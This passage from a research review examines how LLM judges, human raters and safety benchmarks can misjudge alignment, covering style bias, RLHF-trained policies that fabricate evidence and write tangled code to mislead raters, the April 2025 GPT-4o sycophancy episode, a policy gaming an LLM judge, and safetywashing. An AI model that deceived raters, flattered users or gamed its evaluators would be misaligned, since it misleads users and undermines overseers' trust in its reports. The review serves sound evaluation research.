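To find out what drives a judge's verdict, Feuer and colleagues changed Arena-Hard's instructions. Besides an overall preference, the judge now had to state a preference on completeness, conciseness, style, safety and correctness. The team compared models, most of them versions of Llama-3-8B with different post-training, and correlated their scores on each criterion with their overall scores. These are the averages for four judges:

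| Criterion | Correlation with overall score |
|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.963 |
| Correctness | 0.881 |
| Safety | 0.727 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 |

The strong correlation for style doesn't prove that style decided the verdicts, because the same judge gave both the overall preference and the preferences on each criterion. It may have picked a winner first and then rated that answer's style to match. The lower correlation for safety is also hard to interpret, because most of the models had nearly identical safety scores. When scores barely differ, noise makes up more of the variation and weakens any correlation.

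A later paper, *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025), casts further doubt on what judges' ratings of single criteria mean. It measured how well a judge's ratings on the criteria explain its overall verdicts. For one judge on Arena-Hard-Auto, the ratings left more than 90% of the variation in its verdicts unexplained.

A second experiment in *Style Outweighs Substance* is more convincing because it altered the answers themselves. Feuer and colleagues took their best-scoring policy's responses and made one kind of change at a time to all of them. They introduced factual errors by hand, changing one important fact in each response, and used GPT-4o-mini to make the other changes, with instructions to leave the facts alone.

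| Change to every response | Share of the score lost |
|---|---|
| Repetitive, bland wording | 8% |
| One important fact made false | 13% |
| Compressed as far as possible | 63% |
| Obnoxious, sarcastic tone | 96% |

A policy with a score of 40 would drop to about 35 with the errors and to below 2 with the sarcasm. Someone choosing by this score would pick a polite policy that misinforms people over a rude one that doesn't.

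However, the sarcasm was a larger change than the error, since it affected whole responses and the error affected only one fact. The judge was GPT-4o-mini, a small model that may have missed many of the errors. Failing to detect false statements is a different fault from detecting them and not penalizing them, although both let misinformation through.

### Preference training on three models

Feuer and colleagues then asked whether a higher win rate accompanies better behaviour on other tests. They assembled SOS-Bench (Substance Outweighs Style Benchmark) from 19 existing benchmarks with known answers, grouped into world knowledge, instruction following and safety. They compared three 8-billion-parameter policies before and after DPO on the same preference data, UltraFeedback. Each policy had first gone through supervised fine-tuning on a different dataset.

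| Fine-tuning data | Judge's score | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 4.3 → 12.4 (+8.1) | 25.5 → 24.5 (−1.0) | 43.8 → 44.5 (+0.7) | 50.6 → 51.0 (+0.4) |
| Magpie | 18.0 → 40.8 (+22.8) | 23.6 → 21.8 (−1.8) | 36.6 → 38.5 (+1.9) | 43.9 → 48.9 (+5.0) |
| UltraChat | 9.2 → 13.8 (+4.6) | 23.2 → 21.4 (−1.8) | 41.4 → 39.4 (−2.0) | 47.9 → 48.5 (+0.6) |

In all three cases, the judge's score rose much more than any other measure. World knowledge scores fell by more than the margin of error each time, and the changes in instruction following were too small to distinguish from chance.

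*Style Outweighs Substance* states in its abstract that judges' preferences "do not correlate" with safety, world knowledge and instruction following. These three policies only partially support that claim. The Magpie policy had by far the largest gain with the judge and the only large gain in safety. Three policies are too few to establish a correlation or rule one out, but the table does show that the size of a win-rate gain is a poor guide to the size of any other improvement. For example, the Tulu policy's score with the judge almost tripled while its safety score rose by 0.4 points.

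SOS-Bench's definition of alignment is also a problem, because it counts one model as more honest than another if the first scores higher on world knowledge. Feuer and colleagues concede that honesty involves more than this, but correctly argue that a model can't tell the truth without knowing it. Knowledge is still a capability, though. By this rule, policy B in the invented example at the start would count as more honest than policy A, although it misreported its beliefs more often. The losses of 1.0 to 1.8 points are an alignment tax, and the study did not measure whether DPO made these policies less honest.

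By the study's definition, one model is better aligned than another only if it does better on all three factors. Oddly, this means that none of the policies became better aligned, because DPO lowered world knowledge in every case. That includes the Magpie policy, which became safer and followed instructions roughly as well as before. Of the three factors, only safety comes close to measuring what a model tends to do.

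Feuer and colleagues list further limits. They tested four judges on one benchmark, and tried only a few of the possible criteria and alterations. They advise against assuming that other judge-based benchmarks have the same biases. The policies were small, and they left the effect of model size to future work. This matters because Bai and colleagues found in 2022 that RLHF reduced capability in small models but not in large ones. The three policies also shared one preference dataset, which may have shaped all the results in the table.

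### Agreement with human votes

The main argument for win rates is that they predict human preferences at a small fraction of the cost of collecting them. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024), which introduced Arena-Hard-Auto, reports 98.6% agreement with Chatbot Arena's rankings, at $20 per evaluation. AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena was 0.94 even before correcting for length.

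Agreement is lower among models of similar quality. Feuer and colleagues found that, across eight leading models, Arena-Hard had a correlation of 0.81 with Chatbot Arena, but only 0.51 with LiveBench and 0.40 with HELM, two collections of tests with known answers.

A judge that predicts votes well also reproduces the voters' biases, such as Arena users' preference for formatting and dislike of refusals. Dubois and colleagues call Chatbot Arena a "silver standard" because internet users may focus on surface features.

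### Controlling for length

Defenders of win rates also point out that known biases can be removed statistically. Dubois and colleagues ask what the win rate would be if the policy's answers were as long as the baseline's. They first fit a model to the judge's verdicts:

log-odds that the policy wins = model term + φ × tanh(length difference / standard deviation) + instruction term

The model term measures how good the policy is overall compared with the baseline, and the instruction term accounts for some requests being harder than others. The weight φ measures how strongly length affects the verdicts on this policy. Because tanh levels off, a very long answer gains little more than a fairly long one. The second step removes the length term and recalculates the win rate from the other two.

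Suppose the model and instruction terms add up to 0.2, the length coefficient φ is 0.6, and the policy's answer is longer by one standard deviation. The log-odds are then 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.76 = 0.66, which gives a 66% chance of winning. Without the length term, the chance is 55%.

Correcting for length makes the benchmark much harder to game. When one GPT-4 model was asked to be concise or detailed, its ordinary win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, but its length-controlled rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though the increase narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The models that fell furthest on the leaderboard were open models trained with RLHF, which suggests that some of their earlier success came from writing longer responses.

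Correcting for length can also change which reward model looks best. Shinoda and colleagues compared their method with a simple penalty on long answers. For the Llama policy above, their method had the higher ordinary win rate (50.1% against 40.2%), but the penalty had the higher length-controlled win rate (44.5% against 41.9%). Either method could therefore appear to align the policy better if a paper reported only one of these win rates.

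Like the style adjustment for Arena votes, length control can penalise useful detail. It also leaves every other bias in place. Researchers can add terms for features such as lists or bold text, but only if they already suspect that those features influence the judge.

### Newer judges

Most of the judges in *Style Outweighs Substance* are now more than two years old. Studies from 2026 show that only some of the old biases have faded.

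The newest LLM judges show almost no preference for an answer because of its position. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) gave the same tests to two judges from 2024 and five from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Compared with repeating the same prompt, swapping the two answers reversed an extra 37 and 21 verdicts in every 100 for the older judges, and at most an extra 6 for the newer ones.

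Padding no longer helps either, at least in these tests. GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured padded answers, while all five newer judges marked them down. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) also found almost no preference for length among 21 judges on MT-Bench, but notes that it used only one set of instructions and one measure of length. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) found more mixed results. Llama 3.3-70B and two Gemini 2.5 models clearly preferred expanded answers, Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred shorter ones, and GPT-4o had almost no preference.

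Formatting still strongly affected the verdicts of most judges Soumik tested. He gave them pairs of answers with the same content, one in markdown and one in plain prose, and subtracted the share of verdicts for prose from the share for markdown, so a judge that ignored formatting would score 0. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.76, Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.72, Claude Sonnet 4 0.68, Llama 0.40 and GPT-4o 0.10. On 30 of these pairs, two human annotators chose markdown 57% of the time on average, compared with 73% to 97% for every judge except GPT-4o. The human figure is rough because there were only two annotators, but the gap is large.

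Emotional tone also still affects judges. Lukassen and colleagues took pairs in which both answers were correct but one was clearer, and had a language model rewrite one answer in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone. The 2026 judges reacted to tone at least as much as the 2024 judges did. Some of these reactions may be justified, since an emotional rewrite can make an explanation less clear. *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026) reports that writing style also influences judges of scientific ideas.

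Better instructions may not solve this problem. Yorke told GPT-4.1 to put factual and technical accuracy ahead of helpfulness, and the overall score changed by half a point, which is within the margin of error. But the test compared only two models on coding and mathematics, where accuracy probably decided many verdicts already.

In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 21 judges to compare answers on 87 attributes, such as clarity and empathy, with a separate request for each attribute. This avoids some of the difficulty with Feuer and colleagues' first experiment, where one response contained all the ratings. *JudgeProfile* then estimated how much weight each attribute carried in a judge's overall choices. Even when two judges chose different winners, they agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons, so much of their disagreement came from how they weighed the attributes.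 Gemma-4-31B gave following instructions more weight than correctness, and Gemma-3-27B gave empathy more weight than correctness. Researchers who pick a judge therefore also pick its priorities, usually without knowing what they are.

### When the judge and the reward model share a taste

A biased judge is most misleading when the reward model has the same bias. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, points out that reward models and automatic evaluation metrics do the same job, which is to give a model's output a score meant to match human judgement. Metrics, including LLM judges, often produce the training data for reward models, and both can pick up the same accidental patterns, such as a preference for long or confident answers.

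Soumik's figures show how this could inflate a win rate. Gemini 2.5 Pro might label the training pairs for a reward model, which learns to score markdown higher, and the policy then learns to write markdown. If Gemini 2.5 Pro then compares the policy with a baseline that writes the same content in plain prose, a style score of 0.76 corresponds to a win rate of 88%, with ties counted as half a win. The policy would appear much better, although the content of its answers hadn't changed. Real baselines also use markdown, so real gains from this source would be smaller.

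The three policies in *Style Outweighs Substance* may be an example. GPT-4 supplied the preference labels in UltraFeedback, and a later GPT-4 model judged the results. Some of the gain with the judge could come from the policies learning to produce what GPT-4 models rate highly, which would help explain why scores on the other tests changed so little.

*Preference Leakage* (2025) found direct evidence of this kind of favouritism. Judges favour models trained on data from the judge itself, from a model in the same family, or from a model that shares the judge's lineage. The effect is not always decisive. In a small test by Dubois and colleagues, Claude 3 Opus preferred GPT-4 Turbo's answers to its own.

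Even a judge from another company may still share a model's stylistic preferences, since models from Google, Anthropic and Meta all favoured markdown. Different judges can also make the same mistakes. In one of Gehrmann's experiments, LLM judges decided whether a source article supported a summary, and matched human labels in 70% to 74% of cases. If their errors were independent, two such judges would agree about 60% of the time, but Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 agreed 89% of the time. Errors in the human labels may account for part of this, but a second judge's agreement is still weaker confirmation than it appears.

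Strong optimisation makes the problem worse. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that an 8-billion-parameter policy trained against one LLM judge won about 90% of creative-writing comparisons on Arena-Hard v2.0 by misleading the benchmark's judge, not by writing better. Gehrmann draws on Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. He wants researchers who work on reward models and those who work on metrics to share methods and data, but argues that neither can replace the other.

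Shinoda and colleagues acknowledge that their judges may have biases similar to those of the models they evaluated. A control run that rewarded only length and formatting would show how much of a policy's gain in win rate comes from those two features.

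## Human raters who approve of wrong or flattering answers

Researchers usually check LLM judges against human raters, whose preferences were also the main evidence for InstructGPT in 2022. But human raters make mistakes too, and a policy trained on their judgements may learn to write answers they misjudge. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They used tasks with known answers and hid those answers from the raters.

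### A reading task and a programming task

The reading task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages that average 5,000 tokens. The policy had to choose between two answers and argue for its choice. Three to five people with no time limit had already determined which answer was right. In the programming task, the policy wrote Python programs to solve problems from the APPS benchmark. A program counted as correct only if it passed all the tests for its problem, and problems had 34 tests on average.

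The team trained two 7-billion-parameter models, Llama 2 for reading and DeepSeek-Coder for programming, with supervised fine-tuning followed by PPO. For reading, they tried two reward models, a task-specific one trained on people's verdicts on answers and arguments and a general one trained on Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so they gave a program a reward of 1 if it passed the two easiest tests. This rule imitated raters in a pilot study, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The correlation between its results and the raters' verdicts was 0.59, nearly as high as the correlation between raters (0.63).

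The 35 raters for the reading task were native English speakers hired through Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could run the code on their own tests. Raters in both groups earned more money for correct verdicts. They did not know whether an answer came from the policy before or after RLHF, and nobody judged the same question twice.

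| Task and reward | Change in approval (points) | Raters' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. With the task-specific reward model, the raters did worse than chance.

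Approval can rise for two reasons, which a single figure hides:

approval = share right × approval of right answers + share wrong × approval of wrong answers

About 65% of the starting policy's programs were wrong, so the increase in approval of wrong programs, from 29.6% to 47.9%, would add roughly 12 points to overall approval. That is most of the 14.3-point gain, which would have looked like progress in a paper that reported only approval.

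The raters' comments and tests help explain how the policies misled them. On the reading task, both the starting and the trained policies invented evidence, but the trained ones did it more convincingly, for example with made-up statistics. The trained policies also argued more consistently, whereas the starting policy sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. On the programming task, the trained policy wrote more tangled code, so raters had to rely on their own tests, and its incorrect programs often passed all of them. For one problem, its program passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, while the starting policy's program failed the rater's first test but passed 58.3% of the benchmark's.

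Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of raters, depending on the setting, so a few gullible or lazy raters can't explain the results. Raters also spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs (558 seconds on average, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them.

### Training on the true answers

Wen and colleagues also trained policies with a perfect reward, which was 1 only if the answer was right or the program passed every test. They repeated the human evaluation on 160 of the 250 questions for each task. Correctness rose, but approval rose only slightly or fell, so a study that measured only approval would have missed the improvement. Approval of wrong answers increased much less than it had with the imperfect rewards, which suggests that those rewards caused at least part of the larger increase.

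The reading task result has a second possible explanation. The perfect reward did not depend on the policy's argument, so training did nothing to make the arguments more persuasive. Raters often found them unconvincing and said they were unsure. The programming result is easier to interpret because that task had no separate argument to leave out of the reward. Raters on that task became more confident, and their confidence matched the truth more closely.

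### Objections and a failed replication

The raters on the reading task had three minutes for 5,000 tokens of text, which most people need well over ten minutes to read. Even before RLHF, they were wrong more than 40% of the time. The findings may not apply to experts with enough time, and Wen and colleagues did not vary the raters' ability. But they point out that much of the feedback companies use comes from anonymous, untrained people who may spend only a minute on each judgement.

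A more serious objection is that the training for the reading task left little to reward except how convincing an argument sounded. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code and found that the policy had seen only about the first 480 tokens of each passage, and the reward models had seen none of it. According to GPT-4o, 86% to 88% of the shortened passages did not contain enough information to answer the question. The policy could therefore rarely work out the right answer, and the reward model could not recognise it. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, the policy chose the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

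They then gave the full passage to both the policy and the general reward model. They also switched to Llama 3.1 8B, which can read longer texts, and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during RLHF. When they shortened the passages again and hid them from the reward model, but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the text seems to account for most of the improvement.

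Wen and colleagues told critics that they had left the information out on purpose, because real raters often can't check long texts either. This is reasonable to study, but their paper did not mention the omission and described the setup as standard RLHF. The reading result is better understood as an example of what can happen when the reward model can't check the answer. It is weak evidence that RLHF normally makes a policy more persuasive without making it more accurate.

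Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study in their critique, so we don't know whether raters would still approve more of the corrected policy's wrong answers. They also did not rerun the programming experiment, whose training code had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. They consider it unlikely that these faults made the result more conservative, but the programming result is still the stronger of the two results, since most descriptions were complete.

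The missing text also affects whether the results are about alignment. By the Codex paper's standard, a policy that can't find the right answer is not misaligned when it answers wrongly. Inventing a quotation to support a guess is a better example of misalignment, but the study's main figures do not measure how often that happened.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on users' feedback has led to manipulative behaviour in real products. The best-known example is an update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing on 28 April. ChatGPT then had about 500 million weekly users. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

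In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. A longer statement on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, for things such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes to memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

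Before the release, OpenAI's offline tests generally looked good, including those of the model's behaviour, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone, but nobody explicitly reported sycophancy, and OpenAI had no release test for it. OpenAI released the new version because of the positive user results, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

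The user trial was a poor check on the new reward. OpenAI's trials measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, among other things, and the update had trained the model on the same kind of feedback. A model that had learned to get approval by flattering people would probably do well in the trial.

By the Sunday after the release, OpenAI had changed the model's system prompt in response to early use, and it began restoring the previous version the next day. It then promised to treat problems with deception, hallucination and personality as reasons to block a release, even when user trials look good. Until then, the safety tests that could block a release had mostly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release checks, give more weight to expert testers and let volunteers try some models early.

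This is a company's early account of its own mistake, without published scores or training runs that removed one change at a time, so it can't establish how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback. It does show that a model can pass its developer's tests and please its users while becoming less honest with them.

### Why raters reward agreement

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either affirmed what they had done or did not. People who talked to the affirming version became 25% more convinced that they were in the right and 10% less willing to apologise or repair the relationship. But they trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again. In the team's 2025 preprint, participants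 also rated the affirming version's answers about 9% higher in quality.

According to Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026), participants judged chatbots that sided with them to be as objective as chatbots that did not. They apparently did not notice the difference, so telling raters to mark down flattery may not be enough.

Each of these people saw only one kind of answer, whereas reward models usually learn from comparisons. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three collections of human comparisons. They had a language model label whether the user's claim was valid and how strongly each answer agreed with it. They then calculated

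margin = P(preferred answer agrees more) − P(preferred answer agrees less)

| Comparisons | Anthropic's 2022 data | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +10.6% | +8.6% | +1.5% |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| Contested moral or interpersonal claims | +14.7% | +19.6% | +3.3% |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |

The overall preference for agreement is small and partly justified, since a good answer should agree with a valid claim. The 23.4% figure for invalid moral claims on Chatbot Arena, a common source of training data for reward models, is more worrying. Community Alignment, which recruited annotators in five countries to study differences in values, shows a slight preference for the less agreeable answer to such claims. The two datasets also differ in their answers and topics, so the raters alone do not explain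 the gap.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, offer one reason Arena voters might behave this way. Voters usually judge answers to their own questions, so a voter with a mistaken belief may prefer the answer that agrees with it. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that having someone else label the answers would reduce the bias, but they did not test this.

Even a small bias can have a large effect after training. Shapira and colleagues analyse the same penalised objective that underlies DPO. For a prompt that contains a false belief, their result can be written as

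odds of agreeing after training = odds before × M(agreeing) / M(correcting)

where M is the average of exp(reward / β) over the starting policy's answers of each kind. Suppose that raters choose an agreeing answer over a correcting one 55% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this gives agreeing answers a reward about 0.2 higher. If β is also 0.2, the odds of agreeing are multiplied by about 2.7, and a policy that used to endorse the false belief in 20% of its answers now does so in about 40%. The calculation assumes unlimited data and perfect optimisation, so real training may differ.

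To see how common such biases are, the team took factual questions in which the user suggested something false and generated 64 answers to each that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Best-of-N sampling made a policy more sycophantic on those questions and less sycophantic on the rest, as the theory predicts. A reward model's overall effect on sycophancy therefore depends on the mix of prompts as well as on its bias.

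Replacing human raters with an LLM judge may not remove the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with LLM judges and found that its rate of inappropriate agreement was about 3 percentage points higher when the judges' criteria emphasised values such as empathy and social harmony than when they played those values down. The team had picked values likely to cause sycophancy, and randomly chosen values raised the rate in some cases and lowered it in others.

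### Making human ratings informative about alignment

Human ratings are more useful when researchers can check the answers independently and report how often raters approve of right answers and of wrong ones. These two rates show whether a new reward model raised approval only by making wrong answers more acceptable. Looking through a few examples is a weaker check, because wrong answers can fool developers in the same way they fool raters.

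Automatic detectors do not yet reliably catch the errors that human raters miss. Wen and colleagues tested one that uses a model's internal activity. It worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but did little better than chance at detecting the incorrect programs in Wen and colleagues' study.

Raters also need enough time and expertise to find the errors that matter. The programming raters could run the code but still misjudged 31% of the starting policy's programs, so access to tools is not enough. None of these studies varied session length or rater expertise while holding the answers fixed, so the benefit of longer sessions or more expert raters is unknown.

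Researchers can also ask raters specific questions instead of asking for an overall preference, such as whether the answer corrected a false claim, invented a source or left out a risk. Physicians have written criteria of this kind for medical answers. Researchers can also measure what people do after reading an answer. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) recorded the decisions people made after consulting an assistant in a simulated marketplace, and found that paltering did more damage to those decisions after RLHF than before. Paltering means misleading someone with selected true statements, so a rater who checked only whether each statement was true would have missed it.

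A policy that endorses a user's false claim may believe the claim itself, so even a precise question about its conduct needs to be paired with a test of its knowledge. Researchers can test this by also asking the policy about the fact in neutral terms, as in the MASK benchmark. If a reward model made the policy endorse users' false claims less often without changing its accuracy on the neutral questions, it would have improved the policy's honesty rather than its knowledge.

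## Testing whether alignment benchmarks track capability

A policy that scores higher on an alignment benchmark after training with a new reward model may only have become more capable. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) measured how closely scores on alignment and safety benchmarks track general capability across existing models. It found that about half of the benchmarks it examined could be used for what it calls "safetywashing", or presenting gains in capability as progress on safety.

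### From a table of scores to a capability correlation

The method starts with a table of scores that has a row for each of 26 chat models and a column for each of 12 capability benchmarks, such as MMLU and HellaSwag. It then puts the columns on a common scale by subtracting each benchmark's average and dividing by its standard deviation. The resulting columns are labeled z₁ to z₁₂.

Principal component analysis then finds the 12 weights that spread the models' weighted totals as widely as possible, with the squares of the weights adding up to one. This set of weights is the first principal component, and a model's total is its capability score:

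capability score = w₁ × z₁ + w₂ × z₂ + … + w₁₂ × z₁₂

If all the weights were equal, each would be 0.29, and a model one standard deviation above average on every benchmark would score about 3.5. Llama-3 70B Instruct scored 4.58, and a half-billion-parameter Qwen model scored −7.56. The first component captured 71% of the variation in the table, so one number describes these models' abilities fairly well.

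In the last step, the team ranked the models by capability score and by score on a safety benchmark, then calculated the rank correlation between the two, called the benchmark's capability correlation. It is 1 if the rankings are the same and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. On every safety benchmark, a higher score means safer behaviour.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Capability correlation |
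|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Answer quality, as an LLM judge sees it | 0.79 |
| Chatbot Arena | Winning public votes | 0.62 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts designed to bypass safeguards | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text adventure games | −0.50 |
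| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

Ren and colleagues found that capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.675 with one another. MT-Bench, ETHICS and TruthfulQA all correlated more strongly than that with capability, and they conclude that tests of alignment with human preferences largely measure capability.

The comparison makes their case look slightly stronger than it is. A combined score contains less noise than a single benchmark, so correlations with it tend to be higher. Since the first component captures 71% of the variation, a typical capability benchmark should have a correlation of about 0.84 with it (the square root of 0.71). ETHICS and TruthfulQA still look like ordinary capability benchmarks by this standard, but Chatbot Arena's correlation is clearly lower.

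The negative correlations also need careful interpretation. The sycophancy benchmark's correlation with capability is −0.67, about as strong as the average correlation between two capability benchmarks but in the opposite direction. Less capable models tended to be less sycophantic, so a reward model that damaged a policy's abilities might appear to have made it less sycophantic.

### Knowing what is right and doing it

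Ren and colleagues suggest that the difference between knowledge and propensity may explain the contrast between ETHICS and the last two benchmarks in the table. ETHICS tests whether a model can recognise a moral consideration, which takes knowledge. MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test measure what a model tends to do. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of 40 benchmarks, supports the distinction. It reports that on several benchmarks, some agents recognised an action as unsafe and took it anyway.

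But Ren and colleagues warn that researchers should never rely on such distinctions without measuring the correlation. TruthfulQA's designers, for example, wanted to measure a model's tendency to repeat popular falsehoods. Larger models did worse at first because they had learned more of those falsehoods, but even larger models then did better, and scores on the benchmark now track capability.

Some questions in BBQ, a test of social bias, give enough information to work out the answer, and accuracy on these had a correlation of 0.77 with capability. On the ambiguous questions, where the right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell, the correlation was −0.37. BBQ includes the unambiguous questions only as a point of comparison, but Google DeepMind has reported results on them as a safety metric.

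Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 56 benchmarks on 53 models and found that accuracy on BBQ, a test of bias, correlated more strongly with tests of reasoning than with other tests of bias. In one BBQ question, Maria and John often go to the gym, and the model has to answer who is strong. The answer "John" may reflect prejudice, or a failure to recognize that the text doesn't contain the answer. BBQ accuracy is often the only measure of bias that companies report for new commercial models.

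### Many models and one policy

*Safetywashing* correlates alignment benchmark scores with capability across models that differ in size, training data and developer, whereas a claim about a reward model is about how one policy changes during training. Companies that can afford larger models may also do more alignment training, in which case even a perfect measure of alignment would correlate with capability.

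Benchmark scores can also rise with capability across models but not during training. More capable models tend to score higher on MT-Bench, which uses an LLM judge. In the SOS-Bench experiment, however, preference training raised the scores an LLM judge gave three policies while their world knowledge fell.

Ren and colleagues give a mathematical example of the difference. A model is well calibrated if it is right in 70% of the cases where it claims 70% confidence. One common measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, for which lower is better. If a model always reports confidence c and is right with probability p, then

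Brier score = (p − c)² + p × (1 − p)

The first term is the calibration error. The second depends only on accuracy, and it shrinks as accuracy improves for a model that is usually right.

Suppose that model A is right 70% of the time and reports 70% confidence, while model B is right 95% of the time and reports 80%. Their Brier scores, where lower is better, are 0.21 for A and 0.07 for B. B ranks first because it is more accurate, even though A is perfectly calibrated and B is badly calibrated. Across the language models in *Safetywashing*, the Brier score correlated at 0.955 with accuracy, while a measure of calibration error alone correlated at 0.20.

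The Brier score can work well for comparing versions of one model. Suppose model A used to report 90% confidence with the same accuracy as now. Its score would have been 0.25, and the whole improvement to 0.21 would come from better calibration. A measure that misleads when comparing different models can therefore isolate the intended quality when accuracy stays the same.

When researchers compare two reward models by training from the same policy, both runs start with the same capability. But training may change accuracy too, so researchers still have to measure it in both trained policies. Ren and colleagues don't think a rule to hold the model constant is enough, because similar rules were easy to ignore once a benchmark became popular. They prefer benchmarks that exclude capability by design, and want researchers to report every new safety benchmark's correlation with capability.

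A benchmark that has a low correlation with capability may also fail to predict what training will do. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 of the models from *Safetywashing* with GRPO to please simulated users. Half of the users wanted sound advice or a balanced answer, and the other half preferred responses that flattered their views or encouraged a bad decision, such as taking up smoking to stay thin. The reward was a language model's prediction of how satisfied each user would be. Safe answers could also earn high rewards, for example by asking the user a question.

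The team then measured how much more harmfully each policy treated the susceptible users than other users. A second language model rated the harm, and its ratings agreed with human ratings about as well as the human raters agreed with one another. The table shows the correlation between this gap and the models' earlier benchmark scores, which should be strongly negative for a useful safety benchmark.

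| Score before training | Life coach | General advice | Political questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | −0.63 | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| Sycophancy | 0.31 | −0.87 | −0.57 |
| MACHIAVELLI | 0.13 | −0.05 | −0.28 |
| Jailbreaks | −0.09 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

MACHIAVELLI and the jailbreak tests, two of the benchmarks that did not rise with capability, predicted almost nothing. The sycophancy test predicted harm well in the general advice setting, but capability predicted it equally well. Since more capable models are usually more sycophantic, 11 models are too few to show whether sycophancy or capability mattered.

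As life coaches, more capable models also treated susceptible users less harmfully, but in the other two settings they treated them more harmfully. Eshuijs and colleagues traced part of this reversal to the chatbot's role. When they told the general advice chatbot that it was a therapist, the link between size and harm disappeared. The experiment used simulated users, and its models had at most 14 billion parameters, so larger models may behave differently. It does show that a policy's capability and its safety scores before training do not predict how it will respond to a flawed reward.

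### An agent benchmark that a constant answer can beat

Factors other than capability can also raise a safety score. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) audited four benchmarks for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as email or a web browser. In one, R-Judge, a model labels each of 571 records of an agent's actions as safe or unsafe.

R-Judge's main metric is F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are correct, and recall is the share of unsafe records that the model catches:

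F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A program that always answers "unsafe" catches every unsafe record, so its recall is 1. Its precision equals the share of records that really are unsafe, π. Substituting these values gives

F1 = 2π / (1 + π)

In R-Judge, the proportion of unsafe records, π, is 0.527, so a program that labels every record unsafe gets an F1 score of 1.054 / 1.527 = 0.690. Five of the 21 models in the audit scored lower, between 0.30 and 0.57, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. OpenAI's o3-mini recognised 97% of the safe records, more than any other model, but scored only 0.702. If a reward model taught one of the five lower-scoring models to label every record unsafe, that model's F1 score would rise to 0.690, but its judgements would become useless.

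Balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on safe and on unsafe records, avoids this problem because a model that gives every record the same answer scores 0.5, the same as guessing.

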